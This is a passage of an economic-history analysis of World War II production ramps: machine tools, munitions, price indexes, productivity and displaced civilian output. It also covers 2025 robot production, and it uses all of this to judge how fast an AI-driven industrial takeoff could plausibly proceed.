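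A sensible compromise is to start in the year when output regains its earlier peak. For American metalworking that year is 1940, which gives a doubling time of 28 months. German metalworking had regained its 1929 level by 1936. Its doubling time was 57 months from 1936 to 1939 and 59 months from 1939 to 1944. Excluding the recovery, Germany's peacetime and wartime growth rates are nearly the same.

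The closing year needs the same care. Ristuccia and Tooze trace part of their disagreement with Field's earlier work on productivity to his choice of two periods, 1929–41 and 1941–48. The wartime peak falls in the middle of the second period, so it has no effect on a growth rate calculated from the endpoints. American metalworking output dropped by 25% between 1944 and 1945 alone, so a window that ends in 1948 combines the wartime rise with the demobilisation. That window is reasonable for studying lasting productivity gains, but it would make a wartime ramp look far too slow.

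For a product with no earlier peak, the estimator can use a minimum scale instead, starting the window in the first year when output is too large for one new factory to double. American munitions pass this test fairly well, since dropping 1940, the year with the smallest output, lengthens the doubling time to 1944 only from 10 months to 11.

### Did machine-tool output rise fifty-fold?

Machine tools, such as lathes and drills, are powered machines that cut and shape metal parts, including parts for other machines, so their output matters for estimating how fast factories could build more factories. A claim that American machine tool output rose fifty-fold for the war sounds like strong evidence for an industrial explosion.

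The claim is roughly right if the count starts at the bottom of the Depression. American makers shipped about 5,500 machine tools in 1932 and 300,000 in 1942, a 55-fold rise. But they had shipped 50,000 in 1929, so the increase over that earlier peak was sixfold. Measured by value, 1932 was also a low base. NBER's *Machine Tool Shipments Index, Value for United States* fell from 285 in 1929 to 38 in 1932 and stayed there in 1933.

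Machine-tool orders swing this widely because firms buy the machines both to expand and to replace old ones. A factory with 20 lathes that each last 20 years replaces one in a normal year. If demand for its products rises by 5%, it needs 21 lathes and buys two, which doubles its orders, and if demand falls by 5%, it buys none. Industry representatives told the US Senate in 1952 that theirs was a "feast and famine" business.

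Figures for the war years give a much smaller rise. BEA (1942), the US Commerce Department's statistical bureau, expected shipments of 350,000 tools in 1942, worth $1.4 billion. Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* puts the industry's 1939 deliveries at $200 million. That is a sevenfold rise in three years, or a doubling time of 13 months. A BEA (1942) table issued a month earlier gives sales of $443 million for 1940 and implies $771 million for 1941, so the rise was fairly steady, with annual multipliers between 1.7x and 2.2x. These are current prices, so some of the rise may be inflation.

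Other contemporaries used an average as their base. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* (1942) reported the trade association's figures, which put 1942 output at ten normal years' worth. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business said in *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952) that the industry had raised output to more than ten times the prewar average within three years.

The main danger is combining one source's total with another's dates. A 55-fold rise over the ten years from 1932 to 1942 means doubling every 21 months, which is slower than the wartime rate. A forecaster who assumes a fifty-fold rise between 1939 and 1942 would get a doubling time of just over six months. That is twice as fast as the industry's actual wartime growth, and it would make an AI takeoff estimate correspondingly too fast.

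### Increments, S-curves and market size

A second remedy is to report the absolute increase beside the rate. American munitions output rose by $3 billion in 1941, $15.5 billion in 1942, $18 billion in 1943 and $4 billion in 1944. The annual multiplier fell from 4.4x in 1942 to 1.9x in 1943, which on its own suggests that the ramp was slowing, but the dollar increase was larger in 1943 than in any other year.

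An S-curve puts both observations into one description. It represents growth that starts small, speeds up in absolute terms and then levels off near a ceiling. The usual version is the logistic curve:

y = k ÷ (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is output, t is time in years and k is the ceiling. The parameter a sets when output passes half the ceiling, and b, which is negative for a growing industry, sets the speed. Far below the ceiling, output doubles every ln 2 ÷ |b| years. As output rises, its growth rate falls in proportion to the gap between output and the ceiling. The growth rate is half its original value at half the ceiling and a tenth at 90% of the ceiling.

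Harrison fitted this curve to war production in five cases, because growth rates depend heavily on how far a country had already mobilised. The curve fitted four of them well. The last two columns here follow from the fitted values of b.

| Case | Size of b | Early doubling time | Time from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Second World War | 1.80 | 4.6 months | 2.4 years |
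| United Kingdom, First World War | 1.56 | 5.3 months | 2.8 years |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 1.32 | 6.3 months | 3.3 years |
| United Kingdom, Second World War | 1.01 | 8.3 months | 4.4 years |

On the American curve, the doubling time is 4.6 months at the start, 9 months at half the ceiling and nearly four years at 90% of it. One curve can therefore produce most of the conflicting figures that come from different windows. Using curves also makes countries easier to compare. The slowest of these ramps took less than twice as long as the fastest to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

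The method failed for Germany, the fifth case. The best-fitting curve had a ceiling 569 times Germany's actual wartime peak and reached its halfway point only in 1963. Harrison rightly treats this as implausible. The data before the peak rose too steadily to reveal a ceiling, and from 1942 they came from Wagenführ's monthly figures, which share the defects of the ministry's index. Any forecast for a young industry has the same problem, because many different ceilings fit the early part of a curve almost equally well.

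Dividing each year's increase by the size of the market is simpler and needs no fitted curve. For the munitions figures, each country's 1944 output can stand in for the size of its wartime market. In their best years, the United States added 43% of its 1944 output, Germany 29%, the United Kingdom 27% and the Soviet Union 22%. The gap looks far wider in annual growth rates, which peaked at 344% for the United States and 59% for Germany. The American ramp was still the fastest, but much of its apparent lead in growth rates came from its tiny starting base.

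This measure has its own weakness, because nobody knows the final size of a market while it is growing. One can estimate that size from today's sales of the older products the new one might replace, or from the number of jobs it might do, and repeat the calculation for several sizes. If the market is expanding, those sales will make the new product look closer to saturation than it is.

### Robot production in 2025

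Current robot figures show the same base effects. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how fast production grew from 2022 to 2025. Their doubling times imply the annual multipliers and yearly increases in the last two columns.

| Type | 2025 production | Doubling time | Annual multiplier | Increase in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4x | 12,000 |
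| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3x | 46,000 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09x | 46,000 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29x | 3.6 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22x | 5.9 million |

Humanoids grew fastest but added the fewest units. Robotic arms, which took eight years to double, added about as many units as quadrupeds, which took ten months to double. Counted as one industry, the three increased their output by about 18% in a year, a doubling time of 49 months. Counting every robot as one unit is problematic, but the total shows how little the humanoid growth rate affects a wider measure.

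Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend anomalous, both because the numbers are small and because most buyers want the machines for research or marketing, since few humanoids can yet do much useful work. Sales to factories and households could grow faster or slower. Quadrupeds provide better evidence because customers already use them for inspection, security and surveillance. But part of their growth followed Chinese makers undercutting the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and a price drop that large is hard to repeat.

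A forecaster should not read too much into a levelling curve, because growth can resume. Production of robotic arms was already approaching hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s, then stayed on a long plateau until China's manufacturing expansion set off a new wave of growth in the 2010s. An S-curve fitted to the years before that wave would have put the ceiling too low, and an AI that made robotic arms much more useful could raise it again.

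Suppose the world eventually wants a billion humanoids and each lasts ten years. Makers would then have to produce 100 million a year just to replace the ones that wear out. The 12,000 extra humanoids of 2025 are about 0.01% of that. At such a low share, market size would not yet slow growth, so the S-curve allows fast doubling to continue for years, though it does not show that factories and suppliers could keep up.

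### When a low base is informative

A low base is misleading when an industry has produced much more before, as American machine-tool makers had in 1929. It is more useful when the product is new, because firms then have to design it, equip factories, train workers and find suppliers. Denain and Rivière estimate, for example, that American synthetic rubber production was flat before the war and then grew 4.65x a year. The government had no idle rubber plants from an earlier boom to reopen.

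In such cases the time taken to reach a given scale is often more informative than the growth rate. Building the synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with wartime urgency and vast government funding. An annual multiplier of 4.65x makes that sound quicker than it was, because output started so low. For robots, an estimator might ask how long it takes to go from the first hundred machines to a hundred thousand a year.

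Humanoid robots are a new product too, so their six-month doubling is evidence of how quickly a young industry can expand. But their makers can still buy most parts from suppliers that were built up to serve other industries. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current output of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is roughly 30 times the 2025 level, or about five more doublings. Beyond that point, humanoid production can grow only as fast as the supply of reducers, unless designers find a way to use fewer of them.

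## Pricing wartime output: why production indexes disagree

Estimates of how much American industrial production grew between 1939 and 1942 range from 35% to 83%. The low estimate implies a doubling time of seven years, and the high one about three and a half. Both come from careful statisticians and use the same start and end dates. To combine steel, tanks and tinned food into a single figure for industry, a statistician has to decide how much each is worth. That is hard in a war, when governments control prices and factories keep switching products.

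### Why the choice of prices changes the growth rate

A production index adds different goods together by valuing them all at one year's prices. If a plane costs as much as 200 trucks in that year, each plane counts as 200 trucks in every year of the index. The estimator can take the prices from the start of the window or from the end:

Growth at early prices = Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀

Growth at late prices = Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀

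Here q is the quantity of each good and p its price, with 0 for the first year and 1 for the last, and Σ means the sum over all goods. Economists call the first formula a Laspeyres index and the second a Paasche index.

Suppose a country makes only planes and trucks. Over three years it learns to mass-produce planes, and their price halves.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes | 100 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
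| Price of a plane | $200,000 | $100,000 | |
| Trucks | 20,000 | 30,000 | 1.5-fold |
| Price of a truck | $1,000 | $1,000 | |
| Output at year-1 prices | $40m | $230m | 5.75-fold |
| Output at year-4 prices | $30m | $130m | 4.3-fold |

Output doubled every 14 months at early prices and every 17 months at late prices. Each index averages the growth in plane and truck output, weighted by each product's share of first-year output. Planes make up half of that output at early prices but a third at late prices, so their tenfold growth gets less weight in the late-price index.

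This is the Gerschenkron effect, named after the economist Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied it in Soviet machinery. Early prices give faster growth when the goods whose output grows fastest also become cheaper relative to the rest. Mass production often makes them cheaper, so the effect is common in industrial ramps. If shortages make the fastest-growing goods relatively more expensive instead, late prices give faster growth.

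An estimator who starts from spending makes the same choice when picking a deflator. Spending in the example rises 3.25-fold, from $40 million to $130 million. A price index weighted by year-4 quantities falls 43%, and dividing spending by it gives the 5.75-fold rise. A price index weighted by year-1 quantities falls only 25%, and dividing by that gives the 4.3-fold rise.

For robots the gap could be much wider. Suppose robots make up 1% of an economy's output, then robot production rises 100-fold, the price of a robot falls by 90% and nothing else changes. Total output about doubles at early prices but rises by about 10% at late prices. A forecaster who values future robots at today's prices will estimate a much faster AI takeoff than one who uses future prices.

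Statisticians now usually compromise between the two growth rates. A Fisher index takes their geometric mean, which is 5.0-fold for the planes and trucks. A chained index also updates the weights at short intervals and multiplies the resulting growth rates together, so no single year's prices apply to the whole period. According to its *History of the Industrial Production Index*, the US Federal Reserve adopted this method in 1997, which removed an upward bias from its figures.

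### Recounting Soviet munitions

For decades the only summary of Soviet war production was an official index, published in 1965, that put munitions output in 1944 at 2.5 times its 1940 level. Harrison (1989), in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944*, pointed out that the official counts of weapons had risen much faster. In 1944 Soviet factories made four times as many military aircraft as in 1940, more than ten times as many armoured vehicles and 24 times as many submachine guns. Among the main army and air force weapons, only rifle output grew more slowly than the index.

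Harrison found that from 1941 the index almost exactly tracked the defence ministry's spending on munitions at current prices. It therefore measured money spent, and prices had fallen sharply. In 1942 the ministry spent 34 billion roubles on munitions, and officials estimated that the same goods would have cost 10 billion more at 1941 prices. The 1942 price level was therefore 34 ÷ 44, or 77% of its 1941 level. The same calculation for the next two years lowers it to 69% by 1944. Spending tripled between 1940 and 1944, so if prices did not change between 1940 and 1941, the quantity of munitions rose about 4.4-fold.

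To check this, Harrison built a new index from 16 series and valued them at both 1941 and 1944 prices. All but one of the series were counts of weapons or ammunition.

| | Rise, 1940–44 | Doubling time | Rise, 1937–44 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 official index | 2.5-fold | 36 months | | |
| Harrison, 1944 prices | 4.0-fold | 24 months | 9.8-fold | 26 months |
| Harrison, 1941 prices | 4.35-fold | 23 months | 10.6-fold | 25 months |

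Harrison summarizes this as a fourfold expansion from 1940 and a peak of 10 to 11 times the 1937 level, though the 1937 comparison holds only at 1941 prices. Both versions show faster growth than the 3.2-fold rise from 1940 in Goldsmith's table.

The Gerschenkron effect is visible here but small, because nearly all weapons became cheaper together. Between 1941 and 1944 prices fell by 50% for a T-34 tank, 39% for a rifle, 37% for a Pe-2 bomber and 63% for a 122-millimetre howitzer. A fall in all prices changes the deflator, but the two sets of weights give different results only when relative prices change.

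Coverage made a bigger difference than the price year. Harrison included naval munitions, which shrank by 14% while everything else grew. At 1941 prices they account for about a third of the 1940 total. Without them, the same series and weights give a sixfold rise and a doubling time of under 19 months. (That is well above the 4.4-fold rise in deflated army and air force spending, but the spending figure also covered vehicles and communications equipment.)

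Harrison had no separate spending figures for guns and ammunition and had to guess how to divide the total. Changing the guess moved the 1942 index by up to 6% and other years by up to 2%. The index also leaves out improvements within a weapon type, so Harrison regards its growth as a lower bound.

The Soviet historian B. V. Sokolov argued in 1988 that factories must have inflated the weapon counts themselves, since the counts implied that the Soviet Union had often lost two or three times as much equipment as Germany. Harrison considers such losses believable and the counts fairly reliable. Military inspectors had worked inside the arms factories since 1939, and managers openly reported missing their targets in the crisis of 1941.

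### Hours worked as a measure of output

American statisticians had plenty of data on weapons, but the country's main production index made little direct use of them. In 1940 the Federal Reserve extended its monthly index to all of manufacturing. For industries without monthly figures on physical output, such as chemicals and furniture, its staff estimated output from hours worked.

The method appears in *Industrial Materials Output and Total Industrial Production in Peace and War* (Moore 1944), a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The staff calculated output per hour for earlier years and drew a smooth line through the results by hand. They read a figure for each month off the line and multiplied it by hours worked. For 1941 and 1942 all the lines sloped gently upwards, and the line for machinery continued the trend of previous years.

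Suppose a car factory converts to tanks and doubles its hours worked in a year, while the index assumes that output per hour rises by 3%. The index would show 2.06 times as much output, even if the workers had spent half the year waiting for parts and learning to make turrets. Such conversions were common. The Federal Reserve's *Celebrating 100 Years of the Industrial Production Index* (2019) acknowledges that the industry the index called "auto and freight car" was producing large numbers of planes and tanks.

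Most war industries fell into the hours-based group, so its weight grew as they expanded. It made up 32% of the index in 1935–39, 45% in 1942 and 51% by July 1943. It was still more than half in 1944, according to Field. Moore removed the hours-based series to see what difference they made, and compared the result with an index of industrial materials such as steel, petroleum and cotton.

| 1939 = 100 | Moore's materials index | Fed index without hours series | Full Fed index |
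|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 115 | 112 | 114 |
| 1941 | 135 | 133 | 144 |
| 1942 | 135 | 136 | 168 |
| July 1943 | | 136 | 190 |
| Doubling time, 1939–42 | 83 months | 81 months | 48 months |

The three indexes agreed until factories began to convert to war production. From 1941 to 1942 the full index rose by 24 points while the other two hardly moved. Machinery and transport equipment, which the staff estimated from hours worked, accounted for 18 of those points. In October 1943 the Federal Reserve revised the full index and raised the 1942 figure to 183, mainly by changing the hours series. Moore thought the new version was probably more reliable because it used more real production data, but that it was still open to the same objections.

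Hours worked in manufacturing rose by 73% between 1939 and 1942, about twice the increase in materials used. One possible reason is that people were producing less per hour. Another is that industry had moved towards goods such as aircraft, which take more labour per ton of metal. In peacetime a statistician could separate the two by comparing each industry with itself over time, but that doesn't work when the car industry has switched to making tanks.

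Moore illustrated the uncertainty with 35 metalworking industries, where employment rose by 85% between June 1940 and April 1943. By April 1943, 58% of their employees worked in converted plants. Moore assumed that output per worker had risen by 20% in the plants that kept their old product, and tried three assumptions about the converted plants.

| Output per worker in converted plants, relative to the others | Rise in total output | Doubling time |
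|---|---|---|
| Four fifths | 96% | 35 months |
| Equal | 122% | 30 months |
| Five quarters | 154% | 25 months |

Moore thought that a statistician could find ample justification for any of the three.

The materials index is biased in the opposite direction. It covered only about a quarter of industrial production and left out most highly finished goods, so it missed the extra work needed to turn a ton of aluminium into a bomber instead of saucepans. It also used a fixed list of 47 commodities. *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials* (Moore 1944) explains that most products grow quickly when they are new and slowly later on, so a fixed list increasingly understates growth as it ages. Dropping the eight fastest-growing commodities from the index for the First World War cuts its rise between 1914 and 1917 from 32% to 27%. Using 1939 prices instead of 1914 prices has a similar effect,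 reducing the rise to 28%.

Moore concluded that nobody could measure total output across the conversion, and proposed one index for the war years after the conversion and another for peacetime. Materials and total output did converge again after the First World War, with rises of 19% and 20% between 1914 and 1919. But for 1939 to 1942, a forecaster has little evidence beyond the two biases, which suggest that the true rise was more than 35% and may well have been less than 83%.

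The common estimate that American manufacturing output tripled between 1938 and 1943 should therefore be treated with caution. From 1938 to July 1943, the unrevised Fed index, which also includes mining, rose 2.3-fold with the hours series and 1.7-fold without them, for doubling times of about four years and nearly seven years. Using a wartime index of this kind as a precedent probably makes AI takeoff look too fast.

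The same method would err the other way in an automated factory. After 2005 the Federal Reserve went back to using hours worked for 20 industries that it had been tracking by electricity use, including highly automated assembly operations. If robots replaced workers in such an industry, hours would fall while output rose, and the index would understate growth until a fuller survey corrected the assumed productivity.

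### Munitions prices in the national accounts

To estimate the whole economy's output, statisticians instead add up spending and divide by price indexes, so they need a price index for munitions. During the war, economists at the US Commerce Department lacked the data to calculate one and, as Field reports, assumed that munitions prices were flat, so every extra dollar spent on munitions counted as a dollar of extra output.

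*Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs 1992) compares several estimates of real gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP. The doubling times here are based on growth between 1939 and 1944.

| Series | 1944 (1939 = 100) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 version | 192.7 | 5.3 years |
| Commerce Department, 1975 version | 172.5 | 6.4 years |
| Kuznets, revised after the war | 135.8 | 11 years |
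| Kuznets, peacetime definition of output | 122.1 | 17 years |
| Higgs, no military output | 105.4 | 66 years |

In the late 1970s the government began to develop a price index for defence goods, which it later extended back to the war. Munitions prices fall in this index, so measured real output rises faster than it did under the assumption of flat prices. That probably explains much of the difference between the two Commerce Department versions.

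Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, thought the Commerce Department had allowed for too little inflation and mishandled the change in munitions prices relative to civilian ones. In his revised series, he marked down some war goods he considered overpriced and left out soldiers' pay and upkeep. His price index for 1944 was 13.4% above the official one. Adjusting the 1975 Commerce figure for that difference lowers it from 172.5 to about 152. On this rough calculation, prices account for a little over half of the gap between the two series, and the rest comes from what Kuznets counted as output.

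The last two rows of the table depend even more on definitions. Kuznets's peacetime definition includes military spending only where it adds to the stock of durable equipment and buildings. Higgs also removes weapons and military construction, because he considers defence a cost of keeping a society safe enough to produce things, not a final product. Kuznets had considered that argument but held that in a war for national survival, victory was temporarily as important an aim as consumers' welfare, so war output should count.

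Higgs also objects, more radically, to using wartime prices as weights at all. Market prices are useful weights because they reflect both what buyers will give up for a good and what it costs to make one more. From 1942 to 1945 the American government fixed prices, rationed consumer goods, allocated steel and bought the weapons itself. If prices no longer reflected costs or preferences, Higgs argues, adding up output with them is arbitrary, and no estimate of real GNP for those years means much.

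Price controls distorted civilian figures too. Official price indexes missed much of the effect of black markets, shoddier goods and products that had disappeared from the shops. Official figures show total consumption rising about 4 to 5% between 1941 and 1944. Higgs instead divides spending per person by a price index from Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, and finds that consumption per person fell 6% between 1941 and 1943.

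Some economists reply that the standard figures can serve as an index of production even if they are a poor guide to welfare. Higgs rejects this because any total requires valuations, and controlled prices are not real valuations. Field accepts that wartime GDP has a weaker connection to welfare but thinks it still makes sense to ask whether factories became more efficient.

The production argument is stronger for forecasting industrial growth. A forecaster who wants to know how fast an economy could make robots needs to count the machines that factories made, whether or not households wanted them. Excluding munitions would remove most of the ramp from the data. But Higgs is right that the weights remain a problem. The best substitute for a market price is probably the cost of the labour, materials and machinery in each product, and even that requires judging how much of the cost was waste.

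### Did the war make factories more productive?

Field and the economist Robert Gordon draw opposite conclusions from the same war. Much of their dispute concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. With capital weighted at 0.3 and labour at 0.7, as in Field's calculations, the formula is:

TFP growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

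In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argues that wartime production taught firms lasting lessons. Xconomy's *How a War on Climate Change Could Restore Economic Growth in America* (2016) quotes his reason for thinking the gains outlasted the war: "People do not forget." *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) finds instead that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948.

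These estimates differ in scope and dates, and only one of them depends heavily on munitions prices.

| Estimate of TFP growth | Rate per year | Dependence on munitions prices | Main other influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon: whole economy, 1940–50 | about +3.4% | Low | Starting in a year of high unemployment |
| Field: manufacturing, 1941–48 | −1.4% | Low | Counting government-owned factories |
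| Field: manufacturing, 1941–44 | −3.7% | High | Shortages and changes of product |

Gordon measures from 1940, when unemployment was close to 15%, so part of the measured gain in productivity is a rebound from the Depression. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, measures from 1941 to 1948 instead. Over that period, output in the whole economy grew by 4.3% a year and inputs by about 1.7%, so total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 2.6%. Unemployment was still nearly 10% in 1941, and adjusting for that lowers TFP growth to 1.8%, compared with 3.3% for 1929 to 1941. Even with Gordon's adjustments to capital, Field finds slower growth in the war period (1.7%) than in the Depression (2.8%).

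The adjustment for unemployment is less secure than the change of dates because it rests on a rule of thumb that Field derived from a century of data. But few munitions were in production at either end of the window, so their pricing has little effect on any of these figures. Outside this dispute, a review of Gordon's book in The New York Review of Books also raises some doubt about the wartime surge, noting that an alternative productivity series does not show it.

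Field's result for manufacturing between 1941 and 1948 is also fairly safe from the munitions problem. Barely 5% of America's real defence spending for 1940–45 had taken place by December 1941, and by 1948 demobilisation was largely complete. Output grew by 1.98% a year and labour by 1.94%, so output per hour was almost unchanged. The fall in TFP therefore comes from capital. In the 2018 paper Field counted only privately owned capital, which grew by 3.90% a year:

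1.98 − 0.3 × 3.90 − 0.7 × 1.94 = −0.55% a year

Field later added the factories that the government had built and owned, which raised capital growth to 6.75% a year:

1.98 − 0.3 × 6.75 − 0.7 × 1.94 = −1.40% a year

More than half of the measured decline thus depends on how much those factories were worth in 1948. Field describes many of them as poorly suited to peacetime production, and the government sold some for a fraction of what they had cost to build. Valuing them closer to their sale price would make the decline smaller, but it would not reveal the large gain in manufacturing that Gordon's account implies, because output per hour would still be flat.

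The figure for 1941 to 1944 is much less certain. Field uses consumer-goods price indexes to convert the value of manufacturing output into quantities, although munitions made up about 40% of that output in 1944. This amounts to assuming that weapons prices rose as fast as the prices of shoes and refrigerators.

A rough calculation suggests that the wartime decline in TFP could disappear entirely if munitions prices stayed flat, as the Commerce Department assumed. A fall of 3.7% a year for three years leaves TFP about 11% lower. To cancel it, real manufacturing output in 1944 would have to be 12% higher than Field estimates. If munitions were 40% of output, their quantity would have to be about 29% higher. That would be the case if munitions prices had stayed flat while consumer prices rose by 29%. The Friedman–Schwartz index, which covers more than consumer goods, rose by 37% over those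 years.

Field replies that the alternatives may be worse. Falling costs for each model do not prove that munitions as a whole became cheaper, as the B-24 and the B-29 illustrate. Field also cites evidence that does not rely on price indexes. From 1942, firms faced shortages of materials, hoarded what they could get and repeatedly had to stop and restart production.

Productivity also seems to have fallen during other military build-ups. According to a 1946 Bureau of Labor Statistics article, output per worker-hour in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914. Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro studied the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era build-ups together and found that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after each rise in defence spending. The size of the wartime loss remains unknown, but a forecaster who assumes that a rapid switch to making robots would raise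 productivity from the start is therefore likely to overestimate the speed of the early part of an AI takeoff.

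## From one product to the whole economy: value added, shares and displaced output

Between 1940 and 1943, American production of combat munitions doubled about every eight months. Over the same period, most estimates show the whole economy growing fast enough to double in four to six and a half years. To derive the second figure from the first, we need to know how large munitions production was at the start, how much munitions makers bought from other firms, and where the extra workers, metal and factories came from.

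### Weighting each sector by its share

The growth of a total is a weighted average of the growth of its parts:

Total growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

Here g is a sector's growth over the period and s is its share of total value added at the start. If farming makes up 10% of an economy and grows by 20%, it adds two percentage points to total growth.

Suppose a product makes up 1% of output and grows 2.8x a year, the rate for American fighter planes, while everything else stands still.

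| | Product | Everything else | Total | Growth of total | Product's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 99 | 100.0 | | 1% |
| After 1 year | 2.8 | 99 | 101.8 | 1.8% | 3% |
| After 2 years | 7.8 | 99 | 106.8 | 5.0% | 7% |
| After 3 years | 22.0 | 99 | 121.0 | 13.2% | 18% |
| After 4 years | 61.5 | 99 | 160.5 | 32.7% | 38% |

The product grows by 180% a year, doubling every eight months, and total growth accelerates as the product's share of the economy rises. Over the first three years, the economy grows by an average of 6.5% a year, a rate at which it would double in 11 years.

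The Federal Reserve's wartime production index worked in the same way. From the contributions that Moore lists, transport equipment, which included aircraft, ships and tanks, had a weight of just under 9% in 1941. It grew by 78% the next year, which added about seven percentage points to the index, or two fifths of the total increase. (The 78% is an hours-based estimate, so it is itself uncertain.)

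The last rows of the table are less realistic than the first, because they assume the rest of the economy loses nothing. After three years the product's output has risen by an amount equal to 21% of the original economy. Unless productivity improves, making that much more takes about 21% more labour, materials and machinery. Some of these can come from unemployed people and idle plant, or from new factories. The rest have to come from firms that were making something else, whose output then falls.

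If every extra dollar of the product displaces half a dollar of other output, total output grows by 10% over three years instead of 21%. If it displaces a full dollar, total output doesn't grow, however fast the product does, and a product growing 2.8x a year would make up the whole economy in about four and a half years.

### Shipments, parts and double counting

An industry's growth has to be weighted by its share of value added, because its shipments include work done by its suppliers. In 1939, American aircraft makers' shipments were worth 53% more than the value they added. Using shipments as the weight would overstate the industry's contribution to growth by 53%.

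Counting the suppliers' output as well makes the error worse. The Aircraft Industries Association of America breaks down the value of military aircraft output by component. In 1944 airframes were worth $9.2 billion, engines $3.4 billion and propellers $0.5 billion, so complete planes, without spares, were worth about $13.2 billion. Adding the engine and propeller factories' output to that total counts it twice and gives $17.2 billion, which is 30% too much.

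Double counting distorts growth rates less than shares. Engines and propellers made up 40% of the value of a complete plane in 1941 and 30% in 1944. Counting them twice in both years changes the doubling time only from 11.0 months to 11.4. But the inflated total would still overstate aircraft's share of manufacturing, which links the ramp to GDP.

Moore describes an alternative to adding up value added, which avoids double counting by including only finished goods and any change in stocks of unfinished ones. An engine then counts as part of a bomber, or as stock if it has not been installed by the end of the year. Value added suits industrial data better because output figures usually come from individual industries, and it also shows which firms did the work.

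The same problem arises between countries. Under Lend-Lease, the United States supplied its allies with weapons, food and other goods. Harrison points out that the American government counted these goods as its own war spending, and that Britain and the Soviet Union counted them again as theirs. If we credit the goods to the country that paid for them, the war effort peaked at 54% of net national product in the United States and 47% in Britain. If we credit them to the country that used them, it peaked at 47% in the United States and 57% in Britain.

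Harrison also corrects an earlier comparison by the historian B. A. Carroll, who put the British share at 64% and the American at 42%. Carroll had divided British spending by net product and American spending by gross product, which was more than a fifth larger than net product in wartime. The definition of output can therefore make a large difference to a ramping sector's measured share. An estimator who takes the share from one source and the growth of total output from another has to check that both define output the same way.

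### What American factories stopped making

Cars were the largest single loss of civilian output. According to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*, the last civilian car made during the war left the production line on 10 February 1942. More than 500,000 people had been making cars and trucks. Their employers went on to make about a fifth of all American munitions, including 56% of the aircraft engines and 27,000 complete planes.

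By one estimate, aircraft output before the war was worth only 3.5% as much as car output. If prewar car output is set at 100, the two together were worth 103.5. By 1944 the value of aircraft output had risen about 60-fold, to 210, and car output was zero. Aircraft output doubled every ten months, but combined output, which accounts for the lost car production, took about five years to double, or about six times as long. The calculation is rough because it leaves out the trucks and tanks that car makers built and relies on the imperfect prices behind the 60-fold figure.

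Stopping car production freed materials, though not in the proportions that war industries needed. According to Field, the car industry used 18% of the country's steel, 80% of its rubber and 34% of its lead in 1939. Aircraft needed little of any of these. In the second quarter of 1944, aircraft and their engines and propellers used 0.2% of the country's carbon steel but half of its aluminium. Car makers had used only about a tenth of the much smaller prewar supply of aluminium, so the aircraft programme needed new smelters. American aluminium capacity rose from 300 million pounds a year in 1938 to 2.3 billion by the end of the wartime expansion.

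Construction shows displacement within a single industry. The following figures, which Gropman reprints, are in millions of dollars at current prices.

| | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 | Change, 1940–43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public industrial building | 145 | 3,485 | 1,973 | 13.6-fold |
| Military building | 337 | 5,060 | 2,423 | 7.2-fold |
| Private housing | 2,356 | 1,295 | 616 | −74% |
| Highways | 896 | 670 | 410 | −54% |
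| All construction | 6,830 | 13,434 | 7,732 | +13% |

Public industrial building, most of it war plants, grew fast enough to double every ten months, while construction as a whole grew at a rate that would take 17 years to double it. The overall rate depends on the end date, since total construction had nearly doubled by 1942 before falling back. But war plants and army camps also used some of the builders, timber and steel that would otherwise have gone into houses and roads.

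Total employment in Moore's 35 metalworking industries rose sharply, but in the plants that kept their main peacetime product it fell by 22%. Conversion varied enormously, from 7% of workers in the radio and phonograph industry to all of them in the washing machine industry. (Radio makers had less need to convert, because the armed forces wanted radios too.)

How much civilian manufacturing shrank overall depends on which production index is right. Field estimates that munitions made up roughly 40% of manufacturing output in 1944, leaving 60% for everything else. On the full Federal Reserve index, output rose from 114 in 1940 to 190 in July 1943. Sixty percent of 190 is 114, so other production would have been about as large as in 1940. On the index without hours-based series, output rose only from 112 to 136. Sixty percent of 136 is 82, so other production would have fallen by more than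 a quarter.

Both results are approximate, because the calculation applies a 1944 share to 1943 totals and the indexes also cover mining. The uncertainty about wartime prices and productivity also makes it uncertain how much civilian production was displaced. If total output rose as fast as the full index, the United States added a munitions industry to its existing economy, but if it rose only as fast as the slower index, a large part of that industry replaced civilian production.

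### Unemployed workers, longer hours and new plants

The United States could add so much output because it had a lot of unused capacity. Gropman puts unemployment at 8.1 million in 1940 and 0.7 million in 1944. Over those years, nonfarm employment rose by 7 million, while farm employment fell by half a million.

The unemployed could have filled fewer than half of the new places. Besides the 6.5 million extra civilian jobs, the armed forces grew from a few hundred thousand people before the war to more than 12 million at their peak. People who had not been looking for work filled most of the rest. Many of them were women, whose share of the labour force rose from about 26% to 35%.

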